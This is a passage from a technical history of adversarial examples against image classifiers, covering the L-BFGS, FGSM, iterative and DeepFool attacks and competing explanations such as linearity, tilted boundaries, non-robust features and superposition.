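| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
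| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the same perturbation can fool a network trained on a different subset of the data. This is true, but perturbations of the minimum size seldom did so. Examples made for A fooled C only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. The sample may also have been small, since all the transfer rates in the first three rows match whole numbers of errors in 256 images, after rounding. If the sample was 256 images, 5.9% means 15 images.

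The smallest change that fools one network should transfer poorly to another, because the attack stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary between two labels, and the other network's boundary will lie in a slightly different place. Enlarging the change carries the image well past the first boundary and, if the two boundaries roughly agree, past the second as well. After the enlargement, examples made for A fooled C 43% of the time, while noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time. The paper calls this a 40% enlargement, but an increase from 0.06 to 0.1 is about 65%.

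The enlarged examples also suggest that training data mattered more than design. Networks A and B shared their training data, and examples made for one fooled the other 96% and 98% of the time. Between A and C, which shared only a design, the rates were 27% and 43%. Only one network was trained on the second half of the data, so this evidence is weak, but the results rule out the idea that adversarial examples come purely from overfitting to one training set.

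### How unstable can a network be?

Szegedy and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant to describe how a tiny change to an image could grow into a large change in a network's output. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W_k$, adds a constant vector, and replaces negative results with zero. The last operation never moves two points further apart, so if $\phi_k$ stands for layer $k$,

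$$\|\phi_k(x+r) - \phi_k(x)\| \le \|W_k r\| \le \|W_k\| \, \|r\|.$$

Here $\|W_k\|$ is the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector. Each layer can stretch what the previous one has already stretched, so for a network $\phi$ with $K$ such layers the factors multiply:

$$\|\phi(x+r) - \phi(x)\| \le \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|\Big) \|r\|.$$

The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product, which leaves out the network's normalisation layers, is about 793,000.

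This number is only an upper bound. To reach it, a change would have to point in the direction that the first layer stretches most, come out pointing in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through all eight, losing nothing when the network sets negative values to zero. Such a change may not exist. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large bound does not show that a network has adversarial examples, although a small enough bound would prove that it has none nearby.

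AlexNet's bound is much too large to prove anything like that. Suppose the correct label's score is 10 higher than the next highest. To close that gap, the scores have to move by at least $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1. The bound therefore rules out a wrong label only for changes to the image with an L2 norm below $7.1/793{,}000$, or about 0.000009. Changing one pixel by one brightness level has a norm of about 0.004.

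Shalizi found the argument "not very persuasive", noting that a Lipschitz constant describes a function as a whole and not its behaviour near a particular image. The bound also does not explain transfer, as the authors acknowledged. Based on the bound, they suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training.

### The pockets conjecture

The attack found an error very close to every image Szegedy and colleagues tried, which was puzzling because a network that labels nearly all its test images correctly seems to have learned the task. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable, so they almost never turn up in a test set, but dense, so there is one near virtually every test image. They compared the examples to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although every interval contains some. They presented this as a possible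 explanation and acknowledged that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

The comparison isn't literally true, because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. If the correct label scores clearly higher than the others on an image, it also scores highest on every image within some small distance, so the image is surrounded by a region without errors. Likewise, every clear error is surrounded by a region of errors. The size of these regions was an open question.

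Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images to test how large the regions around them are. They made 125 such images for each of three classifiers, two trained on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and tested 100 noisy copies at each noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original distortion to move every copy out of the adversarial region, especially on ImageNet. They concluded that many adversarial images lie in fairly large regions, which would help to explain transfer, because a classifier with a slightly different boundary would still misclassify most of such a region.

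However, an image can withstand noise and still be close to one that the network labels differently. The original images withstood even more noise than the adversarial ones, yet each had an adversarial example close by. The experiment shows that adversarial images are not isolated points, but it doesn't show how far they are from the nearest correctly labelled image. Goodfellow and colleagues also rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets, and instead attributed them to how close to linear these networks are.

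Two members of Shalizi's reading group had other ideas. David Choi wondered whether the effect might be generic in very high dimensions, where most of a region's volume lies close to its surface and so most points are near some boundary. Martin Azizyan observed that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its average error. Shalizi agreed, but implied that it would be hard to prove that such a set of adversarial examples exists.

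Shalizi guessed that the networks were doing exactly what their designers had asked. Training rewards a network for correct labels on the training images and others like them. Even ten million images leave big gaps in the space of possible images, and the training objective does not specify how the network should behave at small scales inside those gaps. He asked whether adding fresh noise to every image each time it was used would help. Goodfellow and colleagues published a test of this idea the following month and found that the noise gave almost no protection.

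### The first adversarial training

If ordinary training leaves gaps, one remedy is to find the errors in those gaps and train on them. Szegedy and colleagues compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which researchers find the examples a model gets wrong and give them more weight in the next round of training.

They trained a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units on both the normal images and a pool of adversarial examples. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network. Each example took a lot of computation to make, and the pool let them reuse it for many weight updates, although older examples became outdated as the network changed.

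Training on altered images helped only when the researchers also attacked the hidden layers. They slightly changed the list of numbers that a layer produced so that the layers above gave a wrong label, then trained those upper layers on the result. Each layer had its own pool of adversarial examples, and training alternated between the pools. Examples for the higher layers seemed more useful than those for the lower layers or the input.

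The network's test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The gain over dropout was therefore around ten images in a test set of 10,000, and the authors called the experiments preliminary.

All of these are error rates on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues hoped that adversarial examples would improve generalisation, and they did not report whether the trained network was harder to attack. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) credits their paper with finding that such training improves robustness, but the paper did not report that result. In 2014, Shalizi had asked whether the training might just be moving the adversarial examples somewhere else.

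The advantage of attacking hidden layers did not hold up well either. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it was found in a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Units with no upper limit can make their outputs so large that a small change to a hidden layer has little effect, so in networks of such units it was usually better to alter only the image.

The computation required kept the experiment small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later measured 2 seconds per image on a small MNIST network. At that speed, making one new adversarial example for each of the 60,000 training images would take 33 hours. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, wrote that training on adversarial examples had never beaten dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark, partly because L-BFGS took too much computation for extensive experiments.

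## The fast gradient sign method, 2014

In December 2014, a year after the L-BFGS results, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an attacker can fool most image classifiers by computing a single gradient instead of running a search. They thought that neural networks have adversarial examples because the networks behave too much like linear classifiers, so they expected an attack that treats the loss as linear to work. The attack worked, although their explanation has held up less well.

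### Deriving the attack

Close to an image $x$, the loss changes roughly in proportion to the change in each pixel. With $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. The best choice is to raise the pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is positive and lower it by $\varepsilon$ if $g_i$ is negative:

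$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. For a three-pixel image with gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the attack changes the pixels by (+0.04, −0.04, +0.04), and the loss should rise by 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032. The third pixel moves as far as the second, even though it affects the loss only a fifth as much, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one less would not let another move more. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the best change is proportional to the gradient.

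The straight line is the only approximation here, and for logistic regression it does no harm. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that turns its score $w \cdot x + b$ into a probability. With labels $y = \pm 1$, its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$, which rises whenever $y(w \cdot x + b)$ falls. Within the budget, an attacker can lower that quantity by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, by moving every pixel against the sign of $y w_i$. At every point the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of $y w$, so its sign gives exactly this change. The worst possible loss (ignoring the limits on legal pixel values) is therefore

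$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b) \,+\, \varepsilon \|w\|_1}\right), \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The formula in the 2014 paper also multiplies the last term by $y$, which must be a slip, because the attack would then lower the loss for every example labelled −1. In practice, the attack worked as the derivation predicts. A logistic regression model that misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s got 99% wrong under the attack at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

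In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single full-sized step can miss the worst point in the permitted region.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start by noting that an image with 256 brightness levels discards any finer detail, so changes smaller than one level should not affect a classifier. But a linear classifier adds up the effects of these changes across all pixels, so they can still shift its score. If its $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, a sign attack that changes each pixel by $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$.

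An ImageNet picture has $n$ = 150,528 inputs. If the average weight size is $m$ = 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the aligned change shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, that is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel. If all the weights are equal in size, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015. The aligned change therefore shifts the score 388 times as much as the random one, though neither moves any pixel by more than one level.

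An MNIST digit has 784 inputs, so with the same average weight, an attacker would have to change every pixel by 192 levels to get a shift of 5.9.

Designers try to keep deep networks close to linear because networks with flat regions are hard to train. Many common units pass positive inputs through unchanged, and designers who use sigmoids try to keep them on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. Flat regions had also stalled the gradient attack that Biggio's group tried on sigmoid networks in 2013. Training and attacking both need a usable gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that models which are "easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

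Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did not think the problem was hopeless. A linear classifier can't keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, but a network with a hidden layer can if it is trained to.

### What one gradient could do

The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time, labelled it a panda with 57.7% confidence. An FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, which is one brightness level on GoogLeNet's input scale, produced a picture that looks the same, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

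On the smaller datasets, Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates over whole test sets.

| Classifier | Test set | ε | Errors under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear, no hidden layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

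A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, so a maxout network is piecewise linear. The CIFAR-10 perturbation size isn't comparable with the usual 8/255, because preprocessing had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The MNIST attack changes every pixel by 0.25, which is easy to see. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" defends this on the ground that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The change is also about four times the average distortion L-BFGS had used to bring small two-layer MNIST networks to 0% accuracy, yet FGSM left the maxout network right on about a tenth of the images. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and the two attacks limit different norms, but it suggests that using one gradient, where L-BFGS might use thousands, makes an attack less effective for the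 same amount of distortion.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" blames linearity, and its main evidence is the RBF network, which responds only to inputs near a stored centre. The network got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but its confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on ordinary test images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because FGSM assumes a straight-line loss and is therefore a poor attack on a model whose loss curves sharply. An attack with many steps had already evaded SVMs with RBF kernels in 2013. Attempts to build a useful deep version of the network also failed, because every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high error even on its training set.

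Images of random noise give better evidence that neural networks are nearly linear. A linear score grows more extreme the further an input lies from the training data, so a nearly linear network should classify even noise with high confidence. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 98.35% of the noise images. The softmax classifier did so on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

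### Broad directions and shared mistakes

Szegedy and colleagues had conjectured that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered regions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and recording the maxout network's score for each digit. The scores changed almost linearly with $\varepsilon$. Once the image had moved far enough in the right direction, it stayed misclassified over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. A plot for one digit is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the noise tests that Tabacof and Valle later ran.

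If the adversarial region is broad, any sufficiently large change that points roughly along the gradient will fool the network, which would help to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. It does not explain why a second network should choose the same wrong label. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggested that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data.

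They tested this by making adversarial examples against the maxout network and running the successful ones through two other models. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as maxout 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that difference arises because the RBF network misclassified fewer of the images. On the images each model misclassified, the softmax classifier's label matched maxout's 84.6% of the time and the RBF network's matched 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would produce a match 11% of the time.

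The softmax figure fits the linear hypothesis well. The RBF figure fits less well, since a model chosen for being nonlinear still agreed more than half the time. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes this agreement to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. But some digits look alike, and two classifiers that share only their training data might both mistake a smudged 4 for a 9. Without a figure for how often the models agree on ordinary mistakes, the test can't show whether they agree because their weights are similar or because the digits are. The paper claims only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of the shared errors.

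Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether each network has its own quirks that would cancel out in an average. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and averaged their outputs. An attack on the whole ensemble caused an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack on just one member still caused 87.9%. A single network under attack had an error rate of 89.4%, so averaging gave almost no protection. The twelve networks shared a design and a training set, which is about the easiest case for transfer, but people usually build ensembles this way.

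"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested the attack on a model that learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, to see whether that knowledge would help it resist the attack. The model misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of attacked ones.

### Does the number of inputs matter?

The best objection to the dimension argument comes from Tanay and Griffin (2016), who point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that adding inputs increases the score itself as well as the attacker's shift. A shift of 5.9 matters when scores are around 3 but hardly matters when they are around 300.

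A short calculation shows what is left of the argument. Suppose that a linear classifier's boundary lies halfway between the average images of two classes, and that $d_i$ is the difference between those averages at pixel $i$. To carry one average image to the boundary, the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big|\sum_i w_i d_i\Big|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\left|\sum_i w_i d_i\right|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

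The right-hand side is half of a weighted average of the per-pixel differences, so adding pixels does not by itself make it larger or smaller. Aligned changes still have about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of random ones, but whether they have more effect than the genuine difference between the classes depends on which differences the classifier relies on.

Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier without adversarial examples. They used two classes of 100-by-100 images, both with random noise on the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images gave the left half zero weight. The classes differ by $d_i = 1$ at every pixel in the right half, so an attacker needs $\varepsilon = 0.5$ to reach the decision boundary, which turns the right half grey. A person would also place that image between the two classes. Linear behaviour in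 10,000 dimensions is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to what the 2014 paper claimed.

They also enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave a linear SVM about fifty times as many inputs. To make the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed changes with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is the same 0.16 per pixel.

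However, enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail, whereas a larger photograph can contain more detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks on three collections, each network at a single size, and found that attacks consistently got easier as the images got larger. One undefended classifier was built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Fooling it on 90% of photographs of vegetable seeds took a root-mean-square change of about 0.34 brightness levels at the smallest size and 0.11 at the largest. That classifier resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so it isn't a clean test of input size, but the other networks showed the same trend.

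The result does not show that the original arithmetic was right. Higher resolution also adds fine detail that a network can learn to use, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the images or the design of the networks. Their measurements do weaken one family of geometric explanations. Several theorems show that in high dimensions almost any boundary passes close to almost every point, but they assume that each class is spread out through the space of possible images. In these collections, the volume that a class occupied shrank at least exponentially with the number of inputs. With the measured values, one of the theorems gives a lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example that is negative and therefore uninformative.

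### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's second objection was that the perturbations look different in linear and deep models. Those that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and roughly resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like static. An explanation that works for the first kind may not work for the second.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The boundary between two classes has to cross this sheet in the right place, but the training images hardly constrain its angle. If the boundary tilts until it nearly lies along the sheet, it still separates the images correctly, but a short step off the sheet can now reach it.

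They worked out how little such a tilt affects accuracy for a linear classifier. Suppose normally distributed data has variance 1 in one direction and $10^{-6}$ in another. Tilting the boundary along the second direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary, because the point's distance shrinks with the cosine of the angle.

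Regularisation limits how closely an SVM fits individual training examples. On the 3s and 7s, strong regularisation tilted the boundary only 5% of a right angle away from the one that compares an image with the two class averages. Weak regularisation tilted it 92% of a right angle, and gave worse test accuracy and small perturbations that looked like static. Tanay and Griffin therefore guessed that deep networks have a nonlinear version of this tilt, caused by overfitting.

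Their mathematics is sound, and it explains why the perturbations are so small and why random noise, which rarely points along the one bad direction, does so little. Their overfitting explanation is much less convincing. When they rescaled each pixel before training, their SVM tilted to 95% of a right angle and misclassified only 1.2% of test digits, fewer than without the rescaling. That classifier had strong adversarial examples but had not overfitted in any ordinary sense. Overfitting also does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that overfit different training sets ought to tilt in different directions.

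Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, use the tilt explanation but leave overfitting aside. They conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions. In support, they observe that the adversarial examples of adversarially trained networks stay closer to the sheet of real images.

### Features that predict well and break easily

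The network may rely on those directions because they are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain faint patterns that do predict the label, and that training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it still does after an attacker has done their worst:

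$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. An attacker can reverse it with a change too small to see.

Their main experiment is a strange one:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, pick a new label and use 100 steps of PGD to alter the image slightly until the classifier assigns it that label.
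3. Give the altered image the new label, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless, a classifier trained on it should do no better on the test set than chance, which is 10% accuracy for CIFAR-10.

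| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine animal groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In it, every dog has the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible content would learn that label for dogs and score close to zero on the test. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations. Gabriel Goh objected to the random version, showing that small traces of the visible features leak into the altered images and can account for a little of the accuracy. Leakage matters much less in the last row because those features lead to the wrong answer.

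Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove the fragile features. They started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented it in the same way as the original, which should carry over only the features that this network uses. Ordinary training on the resulting CIFAR-10 images gave 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% under the same attack after ordinary training on the original images. Changing only the training data had therefore made the network more robust. At a budget of 0.5, however, the network trained on the new images reached only 21.9%, far below the 70.9% from adversarial training, so the filtering was incomplete.

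This account explains transfer better than other explanations. Different networks learn the same fragile features because those features are in the data, and they agree on the wrong label because the perturbation contains real evidence for that label. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

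It is also evidence against the overfitting hypothesis, since a pattern that helps on new test images is not an accident of the training set. It is still compatible with a tilted boundary. A direction in which images vary little, but which helps to predict the label, is a non-robust feature, and a boundary that tilts to use it becomes more accurate and easier to attack. The rescaled SVM with a 1.2% error rate may be an example. Ilyas and colleagues dispute the linear explanation, arguing that some adversarial examples violate the local straight-line approximation and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

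Some adversarial examples do not depend on fragile features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between networks, and found that a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

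Their description of the fragile features as incomprehensible to people may also be overstated. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at a rate well above chance.

### Crowded representations

The features account says what an attack manipulates but not how the network's internals let it happen. Two recent papers propose superposition: a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them can't all be at right angles. With three features spread evenly around a two-dimensional plane, switching one on by 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. In general, if feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and unit direction $v_i$, the network reads feature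 $j$ as

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing their signs so that the terms add up instead of cancelling. This is the 2014 dimension argument applied inside the network, with overlaps between features in place of weights.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 hidden units. When each feature was rarer, the networks packed in more of them, and networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features they packed in. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, and that it could even explain the relabelling experiment, if perturbations carry mixtures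 of useful features.

There is less evidence from real networks, because nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which suggests that features in those networks are less crowded. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, images attacked with PGD activated 351, and images attacked with FGSM activated 128. One-step attacks like FGSM also fool undefended networks, so a network can make a mistake without activating many extra features.

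Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its features. The attacks that PGD found closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. This match is limited evidence for the role of superposition, because the best L2 attack on a linear network is just the gradient direction, which PGD should find with or without superposition. In a more persuasive control, they gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes. The overlaps disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

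In their transfer experiments, networks trained from different random seeds arranged independent input features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement, 98% transferred. As in the features account, the structure of the data determines whether an attack transfers.

On real images, the effect depends on how many dimensions the network has for its classes. Stevinson and colleagues made CIFAR-10 classifiers pass everything through a narrow layer just before the output, then tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would change the other classes' scores. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but 0.16 when they had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but has not been shown to be necessary, and it seems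 to explain little in networks that have enough dimensions for their classes.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how much of image space a network confidently assigns to one class. They sampled that region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the "cat" region extends across nearly all the dimensions of image space, every picture of a dog is close to some part of it.

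Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, down to about 250 dimensions, and random images lay further from those regions. The hypothesis predicts both results, but the two measurements are not independent. Each sample starts from its own random noise, so if a small change is enough to make a network classify the noise as a cat, the samples will still vary in almost every dimension, as the noise did. A high dimension count may therefore partly reflect how close the region is. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014, when a single gradient step turned random noise into a confident "airplane" about a quarter of the time, and airplanes were the hardest of the ten classes.

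## Slower, stronger and query-based attacks, 2015 to 2020

An attacker with more computing time than FGSM needs can recompute the gradient as the image changes. This makes the attack more reliable or lets it succeed with a smaller change. An attacker who cannot compute gradients has to send inputs to the model and learn from its outputs, each of which carries much less information than a gradient.

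### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into a loop called the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big).$$

The clip moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the legal range, back to the nearest allowed value. This is PGD without the random starting point that Mądry and colleagues later added. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one brightness level and took the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps, so an $\varepsilon$ of 16 levels takes 20 steps.

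On ImageNet, untargeted attacks often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. A second version therefore targets the label to which the network gives the lowest probability, and changes the image in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

They attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on a classifier called Inception v3. FGSM halved its accuracy at a budget of two levels, but raising the budget to 32 hardly lowered it further. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48, and the least-likely version made the classifier mislabel most images even at small budgets. The gap between FGSM and iterative methods is widest when the attacker wants a particular label. When Carlini and Wagner chose target labels at random for ImageNet pictures, FGSM reached the target on 2% of images at any step size, and the iterative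 method on 99%.

### The printed-photograph test

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples still fool a network when seen through a camera. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and ran the cropped photographs through Inception v3. Each test used 102 images. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly again once they are photographed.

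| Attack, budget of 16 levels | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attack that used the fewest passes survived best. For the last column, the researchers kept only images on which the digital attack had worked and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. With the iterative attacks, these images were the least durable, although an attacker would expect them to be the most durable. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which a camera destroys. In separate digital tests, brightness and contrast changes had little effect on the attacks, while blur,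 noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the iterative examples.

About 60% of the adversarial examples made from randomly chosen images with the basic iterative method survived being photographed, so the survey by Yuan and colleagues goes too far in concluding that examples made with iterative methods cannot.

An attacker can also include the printer and camera in the attack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment, and this time printing destroyed the changes made by both ordinary FGSM and PGD. The paper instead computed the loss from the network's prediction on the photograph, then passed the gradient back to the image as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. This reduced accuracy on photographs to zero in many cases. The same images worked poorly as digital files, so they too were fitted to the conditions they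 were made under.

### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool, the 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, looks for the smallest L2 change that produces any wrong label. For a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the sign of $f$ gives the label, the answer is exact. The nearest point on the boundary lies straight along $w$, so

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

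For a two-pixel image $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -2$, the score is $1.5 + 2 - 2 = 1.5$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 25$, so DeepFool's change is $-0.06 \times (3, 4) = (-0.18, -0.24)$, which has length 0.3. The new image is (0.32, 0.26), and its score is exactly zero. DeepFool then enlarges the change by 2% to cross the boundary, which brings the score to −0.03. A sign step must move both pixels by 0.214 to reach the boundary. This change is slightly larger than DeepFool's in L2 (0.303 versus 0.3) but smaller in L-infinity (0.214 versus 0.24).

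A deep network's boundaries curve, so DeepFool replaces the network with its straight-line approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With several labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each label $k$ as

$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_{c}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_{c}(x)\|_2},$$

where $c$ is the current label, and heads for the closest. Each step therefore needs a gradient for every label under consideration. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

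On the CIFAR-10 network where L-BFGS had needed more than 50 seconds per image, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds. Its changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, about the same as L-BFGS's (2.4%) and far less than FGSM's (12%). The comparison with FGSM is a little unfair, because FGSM limits the L-infinity norm instead of L2, and the researchers used one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they adapted DeepFool to L-infinity and measured the changes in that norm, FGSM's were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

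### The saliency map attack: changing few pixels

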